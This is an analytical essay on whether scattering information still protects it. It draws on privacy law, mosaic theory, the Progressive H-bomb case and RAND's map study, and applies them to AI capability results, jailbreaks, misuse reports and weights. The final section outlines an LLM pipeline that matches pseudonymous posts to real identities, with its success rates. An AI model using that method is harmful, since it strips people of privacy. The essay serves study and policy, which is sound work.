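# Practical Obscurity and Dangerous AI Information: Does Scattering Still Protect?

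## What practical obscurity is and why paper files provided it

Practical obscurity is the protection information has when no rule forbids access but finding and combining it takes effort. The term comes from American privacy law. Arrest records and court files were open to anyone who asked for them, but they sat in separate offices across the country, and few people had the time or money to collect them. Information about dangerous AI is somewhat similar today. It is scattered across scientific papers, company test results, online forums and incident reports, and some of it could help a person do serious harm. But judges and legal scholars developed practical obscurity for personal data. Applying it to hazardous AI information is not established doctrine, and the argument for doing so needs testing.

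### The Medico case

The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989, in Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The News Media & The Law's *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009) traces the dispute to 1978, when the CBS reporter Robert Schakne and the Reporters Committee, which defends journalists' access to information, asked the FBI for the criminal records of four brothers named Medico. They made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release requested records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Pennsylvania investigators had described the Medico family firm as a legitimate business dominated by organized crime, and the firm had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three of the brothers after they had died, but refused to release anything on the fourth, Charles.

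The document at issue was a "rap sheet", a summary of one person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The FBI held rap sheets on over 24 million people, according to the Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. It compiled them from reports that local, state and federal police forces sent voluntarily. Much of this information was already public somewhere, because courts usually document arrests, convictions and sentences. The reporters asked only for the public parts. An appeals court sided with them, reasoning that a person has at best a minimal privacy interest in facts already on the public record.

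The Supreme Court reversed. Justice John Paul Stevens saw "a vast difference" between the records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might turn up and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". Stevens argued that nobody would have needed the Act to get the summaries if they had been freely available, and that the government's spending on preparing and indexing the files showed that the separate items were hard to obtain. Compiling records could therefore create a stronger privacy interest than the separate entries carried. This reasoning resembles security lawyers' mosaic theory, which holds that harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined. The Court also held that agencies may refuse all such requests about private citizens without weighing each one. Justice Harry Blackmun accepted the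 result but rejected the blanket rule, giving the counterexample of a candidate for Congress convicted of tax fraud five years earlier.

A statutory exemption kept reporters from getting any rap sheet the FBI had on Charles Medico. If one existed, the FBI had already found and combined the records, so the sheet itself was no longer obscure. Forty-seven states also restricted access to criminal-history summaries, and Congress had authorized release only to particular users, such as banks and nuclear licensees. Obscurity was the reason for keeping these summaries secret, but it took law to do it. In *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), the Department of Justice told federal agencies to apply the new standard wherever personal information had once been public, and to treat all requesters alike, on the principle that "disclosure to one is disclosure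 to all".

### What paper made difficult

Anyone searching paper files faced at least six obstacles. A new technology can remove one without removing the others, so they are best considered separately.

A searcher first had to know that a record existed. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), a report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, gives an example involving driving licenses. Suppose Missouri revoked a man's license and he applied for a new one in Illinois without mentioning it. Illinois could discover the revocation only by writing to every other state, and states did this only when an application looked blatantly suspicious. After the federal government set up a National Driver Register, a state could get an answer within 24 hours with a single query.

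Getting a court file also meant visiting the records office and making repeated requests to a clerk, as Surden (2007) describes in *Structural Rights in Privacy*. The papers could be sent instead, but *Digitizing's Downside*, a Law & Liberty essay on criminal records, points out that mailing meant either risking the originals or slowly making copies, and that faxing was expensive. Prosecutors therefore seldom sought out-of-state records of minor convictions, so a person who moved across the country left most of a petty record behind.

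Searching the file took separate work. One court case can generate hundreds or thousands of documents, some of them hundreds of pages long, and before electronic text somebody had to read through them to find the relevant words. Clerks and investigators got tired and missed things. Offices also moved old files to off-site storage, which had its own filing schemes, so the protection tended to grow as a record aged.

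The searcher then had to combine the records, which meant deciding whether two records concerned the same person and whether they meant the same thing. In 1973, the HEW committee thought this was a formidable barrier even with computers. It judged that few organizations, and probably none outside government, could compile dossiers from unrelated systems. In the Driver Register, for example, automatic matching produced about 5,000 possible hits a day. Staff reduced these by hand to about 500 probable ones, and roughly a quarter of those still pointed to the wrong person. That left about 125 people a day who might have to prove that no state had withdrawn their license. Checking is therefore a large part of assembly cost, meaning the time, money and skill needed to find, check and combine scattered pieces.

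The fifth difficulty was copying in bulk. Nobody could quickly copy all of a county's paper court files and sell them. Once Los Angeles put its municipal court dockets into a database, a man named Westbrook sought a copy to resell. The California appeals court refused, and Judge Arleigh Woods wrote that the "aggregate nature of the information" made it both valuable to Westbrook and constitutionally dangerous. Harry Hammitt, who edited a newsletter on open-government law, covered the case for Government Technology and added that a court can expunge a conviction from its own records but not from private copies. The HEW committee had noticed the same problem in the FBI's computerized crime files, where nobody could be certain that a correction would reach everyone who held the original report.

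The committee thought technical defenses could make almost any computer installation safer from theft by outsiders than a comparable paper system. Most leaks from both kinds of system seemed to come from employees who took bribes or did favors for friends. Paper could at most limit how much a dishonest clerk took.

Finally, paper decayed. Ink faded, rodents ate files, sprinklers soaked them, and there was usually no second copy. The Law & Liberty essay describes a man with one felony battery conviction from his youth in the 1980s. In 2012, federal prosecutors tried to charge him as a felon in possession of a firearm. He escaped the charge because the only evidence of the conviction was a note card so degraded that nobody could verify the full name or the fingerprint.

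### Early worries about computers

Well before the Medico case, people foresaw that computers would weaken these obstacles. Karst (1966), in *Legal Controls Over Stored Personal Data*, expected computers to substantially cut the time and marginal cost of investigating any one person. According to *Computerized Criminal Information and Intelligence Systems*, an appendix to the 1973 HEW report, the President's Crime Commission recommended computers for criminal records but, in effect, proposed keeping the records scattered on purpose. It wanted states and localities to keep primary control so that there would be no central file for the executive branch to manipulate.

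The HEW committee also observed that when records are quick and easy to search, organizations stop choosing whom to investigate. Most states found it easier to run every license application through the Driver Register than to pick out the suspicious ones, a habit the committee called "dragnet behavior". These searches included people no official had reason to suspect. To replace some of the protection that the effort of searching had provided, the committee proposed a code of fair information practice with legal penalties. Under the code, no record system could be secret, and no organization could reuse personal data for a new purpose without consent.

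### Cost as a substitute for law

Harry Surden, a legal scholar, later developed a theory to explain this pattern. Law, prices, social norms, and the physical or technical state of the world can all restrain behavior by making it harder or less attractive. A fence is an explicit structural constraint because somebody built it to keep people out. The labor of reading through paper court files is a latent structural constraint because nobody designed it as a safeguard, yet it stopped most people from digging up a stranger's financial details.

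Surden builds on the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who defined one person's (negative) legal right as other people's duty to refrain from some act. If the expense or effort involved reliably makes people refrain from the same act, the person affected has something that works like the right, even though no statute provides it. Surden calls this a constraint-right. A legislature repeals a privacy law in public, by a vote, but a constraint-right disappears when somebody markets a cheaper machine, and policymakers may not notice because they never knew they were relying on it. Surden advises looking for such protections before the technology spreads and deciding openly whether a law should replace them. The new law can also be narrower than the old obstacle, which blocked harmless searches along with harmful ones.

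Surden's account is the most useful one for the AI case, but it treats structural constraints as close to all-or-nothing. On this view, the conduct essentially does not occur while the barrier is in place. That fits a device that caps a car's speed better than a records office, because, as Surden grants, a search through paper was always possible for someone willing to spend the time or money. Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger say this more bluntly in a 2013 essay on the site of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS). They write that competent and determined searchers with the right tools can always get through, and that obscurity deters the less committed.

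Hartzog had by then worked out, with Frederic Stutzman, what obscurity consists of on the internet. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, found the older term a poor fit for the web, because it rests on geography and physical barriers, and online neither distance nor aggregation costs much. Their definition is that information is obscure online if it lacks one or more factors essential to discovering or understanding it. They name four:

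- search visibility, meaning that a search engine can find the information;
- unprotected access, meaning that no password or privacy setting stands in the way;
- identification, meaning that a reader can link the content to a particular person;
- clarity, meaning that a reader who finds the content can understand it.

The more of these factors are present, the less obscure the information. A blog that search engines don't index and only invited readers can open is almost completely obscure. A public Twitter account with a first name and a blurry photograph is only slightly obscure. Hartzog and Stutzman give the factors no fixed weights, since how much each matters depends on the setting. Lack of identification protects people less than it did when they wrote, because language models can now identify some pseudonymous users from their posts. Clarity deserves more attention than it usually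 gets. Hartzog and Stutzman's examples are teenagers whose messages only friends can decode, but the factor also applies to a technical document that anyone can download and few can understand.

### Does the doctrine hide public facts?

Surden notes that public court files can contain social security numbers and financial data. The labor of searching through paper kept most people from finding this information. When courts put searchable documents on public websites, they removed much of that labor and the protection it provided.

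Journalists have objected to the doctrine from the start. Davis (2001), in *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*, argued that it turns public documents into private ones merely because they are hard to find, and then keeps them closed just when computers could make them useful. Charles Davis, who directed a freedom-of-information center at the University of Missouri, examined more than 60 later federal rulings that relied on the Medico decision. In one, the court denied a journalist records about a Texas sheriff who had helped smuggle 2,421 pounds of cocaine, because the journalist had no compelling evidence of illegal conduct by the agency itself. According to the Reporters Committee's magazine, requesters in such cases must show that the documents would reveal something about government, which is hard to do without the documents. The magazine also cites a man who was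 denied papers he had obtained the same way years earlier, on the ground that they were no longer freely available.

These are serious drawbacks, although obscurity does not cause all of them. Davis concedes that later courts seldom discuss practical obscurity. They rely mostly on another part of the ruling, which limits the public interest to information that directly shows what the government is doing.

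Utah's Judicial Council accepted in 2004 that protecting a compilation of public records sounds odd, but held that practical obscurity kept a "delicate balance" between open courts and a minimum of personal privacy. It recommended online access anyway. Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, made the point more simply at a conference on the decision, saying that "We do have privacy because we have practical obscurity." This seems right as a description of how people's secrets had stayed secret.

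The Medico rule does not answer an objection that Hammitt raised soon after the ruling. A news organization could lawfully send reporters to courthouses and police stations across the country, copy the public records and build its own searchable database. The rule binds the FBI as the holder of one compilation, but not anyone willing to gather the records again. California's courts tried to close that gap in the Westbrook case, which caused confusion. Officials in Alameda County shut the public out of court indexes, then reopened them after newspapers protested, with some information redacted. A rule about the compiled copy can be enforced, but protection for the scattered originals still depends on how much work it takes to gather them.

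### Five kinds of AI material

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Personal records and a recipe for a pathogen both fit the definition, but they differ in who gets hurt and in how many searchers it takes to cause the harm. The Supreme Court worried about employers, landlords, lenders and curious neighbors, a large group most of whom would not search very hard. An obstacle that turns away nine in ten of them prevents most of the harm. With dangerous technical information, the one who gets through may be enough to cause the harm. Practical obscurity is therefore at a disadvantage with such information, and how much it can still protect depends on the material.

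Hazardous knowledge is technical knowledge, for example in biology or computer security, that could help someone cause serious harm. It is the kind of dangerous information most like the old paper files, because it is scattered across papers, manuals, forums and the memories of experienced people. People no longer have to travel to read what is online, and copying it is free. They may still find it hard to search a huge literature, tell sound claims from mistaken ones, fit them together and understand the result. The last difficulty concerns what Hartzog and Stutzman call clarity, and it could outlast the others, since a person can have every page of a procedure and still be unable to carry it out.

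Capability test results are the main form of information about what dangerous things an AI model can do or help with. Developers, outside evaluators and government institutes produce them. Access rules keep unpublished results secret, which is a different protection from obscurity. An outsider may not know that a given test took place, which is the first of the paper-era obstacles. Published results are easy to find and copy, but they can be awkward to combine when testers use different tasks and scoring. The HEW committee said much the same about school records from different states. Results also go out of date when a new model replaces the one tested, which is a kind of loss over time even though the old numbers remain readable.

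Scattering seems to offer less protection when the information is about known weaknesses of models. A typical example is a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. One working jailbreak can be enough, with nothing to combine, and a person can paste it into a message in seconds. They may still have trouble learning that it exists and finding it among many that have stopped working. A developer who fixes the weakness makes the old description useless, much as fading ink did to the note card, but the developer cannot do this for a model whose weights are already on other people's machines.

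Misuse information consists of known weaknesses and misuse reports, which describe how people have used AI for harm or tried to. The reports are scattered like the police files behind a rap sheet. Companies, agencies and newsrooms each hold some in their own formats, and two reports may describe the same incident without anyone noticing. It may still be hard to learn that a report exists, find it and combine it with others. These obstacles also hinder people who want to learn from the incidents, just as the Medico ruling left similar obstacles in place for reporters.

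Model weights, the numerical parameters that a developer obtains by training, barely fit the scheme because they are a finished product, which leaves a thief nothing to assemble. While the developer keeps them private, access controls protect them. The only paper-era obstacle that still matters is the difficulty of bulk copying, since a large model's files are big and moving them out of a company takes time and may attract notice. Open weights, which a developer releases for anyone to download, have neither protection, and a user needs only suitable hardware to run them.

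## How combining harmless pieces can create a risk

Hazardous knowledge and misuse reports both come in pieces. Scattering the pieces protects them only if they reveal more together than apart and joining them takes effort. Intelligence agencies, courts and database designers dealt with the risk of combining harmless pieces long before language models. Their experience suggests that the danger is real but that officials can easily exaggerate it.

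### Mosaic theory in intelligence and law

Mosaic theory started as a working rule of intelligence analysis. David Pozen wrote the first detailed study of how the rule developed in American information law, published in the Yale Law Journal in December 2005. In the abstract, reproduced in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, he writes that combining pieces of information shows how they relate, which makes the mosaic "worth more than the sum of its parts".

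Agencies act on this rule when they collect information. In late 2005, American intelligence officials opened a center to gather freely available material, including foreign news reports, websites and slogans on T-shirts. Analysts increasingly use language models to find patterns across massive datasets, according to *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026).

Agencies also use the rule to refuse requests. If American analysts can build a secret out of scraps, foreign analysts can too, so an agency has a reason to withhold a scrap that looks harmless. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted this reasoning in *Halperin v. CIA* (1980). It compared an item of intelligence to a jigsaw piece, which may help place other pieces "even when the individual piece is not of obvious importance in itself". The court repeated the passage in *Shapiro v. United States Department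 of Justice* (2019).

According to Pozen, agencies began asserting the theory more aggressively after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The D.C. Circuit let the Justice Department withhold information about hundreds of people it had detained after the attacks. In North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft, another appeals court let the government close detainees' immigration hearings to the press and public. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* quotes that court's reasoning that terrorists could use what came out at a hearing to change their methods, and could work out from what was missing what investigators had yet to discover.

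This has some merit because a gap in the evidence can be informative. But no hearing could pass such a test, because both the presence and the absence of a fact count against opening it to the public. Pozen concludes that mosaic theory is "essentially valid" but that its users have applied it in ways nobody can falsify. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, he called the hearings case perhaps the most egregious example. The court had closed a whole class of hearings without looking at the issues in any of them, and had said it could not see the mosaic itself.

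Agencies analyze intelligence for a living and may know best which details matter. Pozen accepted that judges should defer to their plausible claims, but only after examining them. His model was Gerstein v. Department of Justice, in which a reporter asked for summary statistics on search warrants that the FBI could carry out without immediately telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could learn the pattern of use and adapt. The court did its own analysis, found the argument too weak, and ordered the FBI to release the figures. Pozen knew of no other case in which a mosaic claim had failed under the Freedom of Information Act, although he noted that the government wins most national security cases anyway.

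Pozen also observed that people always combine new information with what they already know, so every request for records is essentially a mosaic case. This seems right, and it means that invoking the theory adds little to a case for secrecy until somebody says which pieces combine and what they would reveal. Jaffer (2010) similarly writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument.

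Privacy lawyers later used the argument against the government. The Supreme Court had already used similar reasoning to protect rap sheets in the Medico case. In United States v. Maynard, the D.C. Circuit held that nearly a month of GPS tracking could reveal a full picture of a driver's life, even though each trip revealed little. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the majority relied on the physical act of attaching the device, but two concurring opinions supported some version of the mosaic approach. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has asked how a court can tell when there are enough pieces to form a mosaic, and nobody has a precise answer. In *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*, Pallitto (2012) objects that the concept has served both to restrict what the public can learn and to expand what the government can learn.

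### Inference and aggregation

Database designers had to decide which users could see which items, so they needed a more exact account than a metaphor. *NCSC Technical Report*, written by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, separates two problems that mosaic theory tends to treat as one.

Inference means deducing a protected fact from permitted ones. Suppose an office of three people keeps individual salaries secret but publishes the average, $60,000. Someone who knows that two of the employees earn $50,000 and $55,000 can calculate that the third earns $75,000 without breaking into any records. Hiding the third salary doesn't protect it while the average and the other two salaries remain available.

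In aggregation, a collection is more sensitive than any of the items in it. Ashby and colleagues give the example of companies and government agencies whose names may be public, while the fact that a particular company works for a particular agency is secret. The link is sensitive in that example, but in other cases the sensitivity comes from the number of similar records in one place. A single rap sheet is sensitive mainly because of its links, while the FBI's whole collection was sensitive partly because of its size. When Ashby and colleagues wrote, designers could already control links by labeling the data appropriately, but controlling access by quantity was still a research problem.

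An inference can also fall short of proof. The report distinguishes deductions that follow strictly from the available data, deductions that work if the user adds an assumption, and evidence that makes the secret probable to a degree its owner can't accept. Such evidence may be enough for an adversary, who can often act on a good guess.

Many researchers simplified the problem by considering only inferences from data inside the database. Ashby and colleagues warned that real adversaries also use specialist knowledge, common knowledge and common sense. They may even learn from a record's absence, or from its disappearance after somebody upgrades its classification. The owner of a database therefore cannot know what each reader could infer from it. This gives some support to the agencies' caution, but also makes their claims harder to check.

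### When assembly pays

A simple model helps to show when scattering protects information. Suppose an adversary wants a result worth V, such as a damaging fact about someone, and has a chance p of getting it by combining n pieces. Finding and checking the first piece costs c₁, the second c₂, and so on, and combining them all costs a further k. Assembly is worthwhile when

p × V > (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) + k

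The right-hand side is the assembly cost. Practical obscurity works for as long as this stays above the expected value on the left.

To use invented figures, suppose a person's criminal record might be in any of ten courthouses. Searching each courthouse costs $150 and reconciling the files costs $500, for a total of $2,000 per person. Looking the person up in a commercial database that holds the same records costs $5.

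Suppose a hidden conviction is worth $10,000 to a blackmailer. A $2,000 search through the courthouses is profitable only if the chance of finding one is above 20 percent, so the blackmailer must already have a fairly good reason to suspect the person. A $5 database search is profitable at any chance above 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. If one person in a hundred has such a conviction, searching 1,000 people at random would turn up about ten, worth $100,000 in total. Those searches would cost $2 million through the courthouses and $5,000 through the database.

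Making records easy to combine most affects people whom nobody had any reason to investigate. The database also speeds up the search for a strong suspect's record, but a determined blackmailer would eventually have found that record without it. The states' dragnet searches of the National Driver Register also covered people nobody had reason to investigate, though without any malice.

A dossier is still useful if it lacks the records from one courthouse, but a technical procedure may fail completely if one step is wrong. If a procedure has ten pieces and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, all ten are right only about 35 percent of the time. If checking raises each piece's chance to 99 percent, the chance that all ten are right rises to about 90 percent. A document that only identifies the correct pieces can therefore help an adversary a great deal, even if it contains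 no new facts.

An adversary may also have several routes to the same result and can take the cheapest. Withholding a piece needed for that route then raises the cost only to that of the next cheapest. If one courthouse seals a file that cost $150 to get, but the adversary can find the conviction in a newspaper archive for $200, the total rises from $2,000 to $2,050.

The model has obvious limits. It is expressed in dollars, which suits a blackmailer better than a government or a terrorist group. Some adversaries will abandon a worthwhile project because of a fixed budget or a deadline, while others will continue almost regardless of expense. The model also assumes that the adversary knows which pieces to look for, an assumption that was central to the best-known court case about assembling dangerous technical knowledge.

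### The hydrogen-bomb article

In February 1979, the American magazine The Progressive asked the Department of Energy to check the technical accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had taken everything in it from unclassified sources. Officials concluded that parts of the article contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine declined, and the government sued.

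In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped publication of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. The government had argued that it could restrain the publication of information taken from the public domain if, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate and irreparable harm. The defendants replied that anyone who searched diligently could find what Morland had found.

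Warren accepted that some of the material had appeared in scattered public sources, but found the article more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in print. He also found that it contained vital concepts that were not public. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the public literature did not express or reveal the manuscript's design concepts. If Warren and Bethe were right, the case was only partly about combining harmless pieces, since at least one piece was both new and harmful.

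Warren's remarks on skill are more useful for the mosaic question. Warren said Morland needed enough expertise "to recognize relevant, as opposed to irrelevant, information" and to ask the right questions or guess correctly. He gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. The photograph was public, but very few readers could have done the calculation. Warren also described how French physicists in the late 1930s missed a seemingly elementary point about chain reactions, and no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

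Morland had already done much of the work of finding, checking and combining the information, and publication would have spared every reader that work. Warren thought this could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", but he did not think it would give anyone a bomb. That still required a large industrial base and a group of capable scientists. As he wrote, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." His concern was that a country could develop the bomb sooner, and he thought a few years could matter enormously with a weapon of this kind.

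The defendants disputed how much time the article would save. In affidavits from *The United States vs. The Progressive*, experts counted eleven lines of the manuscript that described the basic conceptual secret. They thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could deduce the secret from public documents and a common understanding of physics.

It then emerged that officials had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, and that the Los Alamos library had kept them on its open shelves for several years. In a recording from MPR (1979), a Minnesota public radio network, the magazine's editor read out the government's concession that a competent scientist who had read one of the reports "would derive no significant additional information or benefit" from Morland's article.

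In June, Warren kept the injunction in place in the U.S. District Court's second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* opinion (1979). He held that a mistaken declassification did not legally put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had seen them. The ruling settled the reports' legal status, but not whether obscurity had kept anyone from finding them. The injunction could not take back knowledge that someone had already gained from them.

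Warren's reasoning was stronger on the newspaper and magazine articles that the defendants cited as proof that the secret was out. The government dismissed them as a "literature of speculation". Warren agreed that specifying the key concepts was very different from mentioning many that might or might not matter. He also relied on an earlier ruling that readers discount rumors about secrets but believe officials who are in a position to know. Official confirmation reduces the work of checking, sometimes to almost nothing. This was a problem for the government too, because by suing it told the world that Morland had got something important right.

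The injunction did not last. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* describes how physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, also set out the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. One newspaper published his letter, and several others threatened to. The government gave up, and The Progressive ran the article in November 1979.

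Selecting and checking scattered facts took real work, so Warren seems to have been right to treat a correct synthesis as different from its sources. But once one person had done that work, the government seemingly could not keep others from repeating or copying it, and the lawsuit seems to have made more people want to try (an attention hazard, in Bostrom's terms). The government had feared that the article would save time for a country trying to build a bomb, but the episode does not show how much time it would have saved.

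### The FBI's Operation Mosaic

In 1982 the FBI's director, William Webster, published an article describing "Operation Mosaic", in which the FBI apparently tried to test mosaic theory directly. According to the D.C. Circuit's 2019 opinion in the Shapiro case, Webster was concerned that a reader could combine innocuous-looking records the FBI had released under the Freedom of Information Act with records from another release, or with personal knowledge, and so learn about sensitive sources or investigations. He thought the effect was perhaps greatest in organized crime and foreign counterintelligence.

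Readers' personal knowledge makes it hard to censor records safely, because the censor does not know what each reader already knows. A gang member who reads a censored report, for example, already knows who attended which meeting and may need only a date to identify the informer.

However, the court's opinion contains no results from the test. It omits how many files the FBI combined, how many secrets this revealed, and how long it took. Operation Mosaic is therefore evidence that the FBI took the theory seriously, but very little evidence of how often mosaics succeed. The FBI also wanted to release fewer records, which gave it a reason to prefer finding that mosaics work.

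The opinion stems from a request by a researcher, Ryan Shapiro, for the FBI's files on the subject. The FBI told him it had none that met his request. Shapiro then requested the records of how the FBI had handled his requests, and received a spreadsheet listing 28 files that staff had first marked as responsive or potentially responsive. A separate search for the phrase "Operation Mosaic" produced five files. Two concerned a human trafficking operation involving a business with "Mosaic" in its name. An FBI official said only that the other three contained "counterintelligence and organized crime information".

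Shapiro pointed out that these were the same two fields Webster had singled out in 1982. The court agreed that the FBI had to explain itself better, both about these three files and about most of those on the spreadsheet, and sent the case back. It also remarked that the FBI might not have needed to release the spreadsheet. Shapiro had in effect built a small mosaic of his own from an old article, an administrative by-product and a vague official statement. It convinced the judges that the question was still open, though it did not prove what was in the files.

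AI has revived this worry. HSToday's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* describes a 2026 study by a researcher named Simmons, who argues that AI can combine seemingly unrelated details from many releases into something sensitive. The Act doesn't require people to say why they want a record, so an adversary could spread strategic requests over months or years, and an official who reviews each request separately would have trouble noticing. The argument is plausible, but as with Webster's, no one can say how much information to withhold until someone measures how often the method succeeds.

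### RAND's survey of public maps

The best numbers come from *Mapping the Risks*, a study of maps that RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published in full in 2004. After the September 11 attacks, some US agencies cut off public access to maps, aerial images and similar data, fearing that terrorists would use them to choose and plan attacks. Two federal mapping agencies asked RAND to find out whether the fear was justified.

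The researchers first imagined a range of attacks on American sites and worked out what information each would require. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and picked out 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details. For comparison, they examined more than 300 sources outside the federal government. For each federal dataset, they asked whether it would be useful to an attacker and whether the attacker could get the same information elsewhere.

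Fewer than 6 percent of the 629 datasets, or at most 37, looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1 percent, or at most six, looked both useful and hard to find elsewhere, and agencies had already withdrawn those or put them behind passwords. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attacker.

Other sources often had the same information. In one case study, a federal map showed an oil platform off the California coast, as did a commercial nautical chart and a county map. Taking down the federal map would have hidden very little, and boat crews need accurate charts.

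In their summary *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) report that information for choosing a target was abundant. Planning an attack took detailed, current knowledge of a site's layout, weak points and security, and little of this was public. Attackers were more likely to get it by watching the site, reading textbooks and trade journals, or talking to people who knew how such facilities worked. The full study makes an exception for data that reveals a little-known weak point, such as a choke point in a power grid.

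Attackers could also change their plans. Someone who could not learn enough about one site could choose another, or use a cruder method that required less precise information. RAND expected many attackers to settle for an attack that was good enough. The simple model above does not account for this because it treats the result as fixed. Withholding information about one result is less likely to stop an adversary who would accept many others.

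The study has a serious gap as a test of mosaic theory because it excluded new and sensitive information that somebody might create by combining data from different sources. The researchers examined datasets one at a time, and a believer in the theory would say that this is how reviewers miss a mosaic. The researchers acknowledged that attackers might combine separate items, but answered that anyone worried about this should specify how an attacker would use them, and Pozen would probably agree.

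The finding about substitutes still matters for mosaics, because removing a piece from a federal website will not keep it out of a combination if an attacker can get it from a county map or a chart shop, however dangerous the combination might be. The survey also gives a rough idea of how much work assembly took at the time. Professional researchers spent several person-months just identifying and examining federal sources, although an attacker interested in a single site would have had much less to search.

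### When withholding one piece helps

Withholding one piece can stop an adversary from assembling the whole only if every remaining route takes too many resources or is too unlikely to work. The piece must therefore be necessary, hard to replace, and impossible for the adversary to deduce from the rest. If any of these conditions fails, another route remains open.

The three-person office shows how easily a condition can fail. Suppose the office stops publishing its average salary. If the third employee has mentioned their pay online, nobody needs the average. If an old annual report contains the same average, a reader can use that. If the total payroll is public, a reader can divide it by three to get the average.

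None of the datasets in RAND's survey was critical to an attack, so they all failed the first condition, and most of the useful ones also failed the second. In the Progressive case, Warren believed that at least one concept met all three. The defendants' experts thought competent scientists could deduce it, and anyone who had found the reports on the library shelves had a ready substitute. Nobody can apply the conditions to Operation Mosaic without knowing which records the FBI combined.

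These conditions also make a mosaic claim easier to check. An official who wants to withhold a record can say what result they fear, which other pieces an adversary would need, and why no other source would do. If those details are sensitive, a judge can hear them in private, as Warren did in June 1979. The answers will often be uncertain because the official cannot know everything an adversary has. But a claim that names the pieces can be shown to be wrong, which improves on the reasoning in the immigration hearings case.

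A piece that meets the conditions may stop meeting them if somebody publishes a substitute or a better-equipped reader deduces what earlier ones could not. Withholding it can still be worthwhile if the delay gives people time to prepare. RAND also advises officials to weigh the harm to everyone else who uses the information. Emergency crews, for example, need current maps even if an attacker might want them too.

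## How far language models have cut the cost of assembling personal information

Well before language models, computer scientists showed how few facts it takes to pick out one person. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated from census data that ZIP code, gender and date of birth were probably enough to single out 87 percent of Americans. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* later put the figure at 63 percent. Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave all three facts beside each voter's name, so anyone could match it to hospital records that gave the same facts without names. According to Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, this is how Sweeney found the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of the state. *Robust De-anonymization of Large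 Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) examined movie ratings that Netflix had published, without names, for about 500,000 subscribers. Eight ratings with rough dates singled out 99 percent of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Both methods needed structured data, meaning tables that a program can compare column by column. Most of what people reveal about themselves online is in ordinary prose, which a person had to read.

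### Matching accounts to names

Language models can now do that reading, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). Their study is the most direct measurement of practical obscurity failing, and they conclude that the "practical obscurity protecting pseudonymous users online no longer holds".

The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The researchers then gave each summary to an AI agent, a model that can search the web by itself, and asked it to identify the user. The agent identified 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly declined to answer for the others.

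Recall is the share of findable people whom the attacker identifies correctly, here 226 out of 338, or 67 percent. Precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are right, here 226 out of 251, or 90 percent. An attacker can usually raise precision by answering only when confident, but then finds fewer people.

Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile, and all the agent experiments together cost less than $2,000. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the agent did in minutes what could take a dedicated human investigator hours.

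A web agent relies on a search engine whose workings are hidden, so it is hard to tell what the model itself contributes. For larger tests, the researchers therefore built a system with four stages:

1. Extract: a model reads a person's posts and lists identifying clues, such as their city, job and interests.
2. Search: software turns each list into numbers that are close together when the descriptions are similar, and picks out the nearest candidates.
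3. Reason: a stronger model compares the shortlisted candidates and chooses the likeliest match, or none.
4. Calibrate: the system scores its confidence in each match, and the attacker discards those below a chosen threshold.

The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each owner's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99 percent precision, a version of the Netflix method correctly identified 0.1 percent of the owners, or about one person. The search stage alone identified 4.4 percent, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1 percent, or about 445 people. A separate analysis in the same study gives 33 percent for the full pool, so the exact figure seems somewhat unstable. Most of the gain came from comparing candidates and rejecting wrong ones, the kind of checking that the staff of the National Driver Register did by hand.

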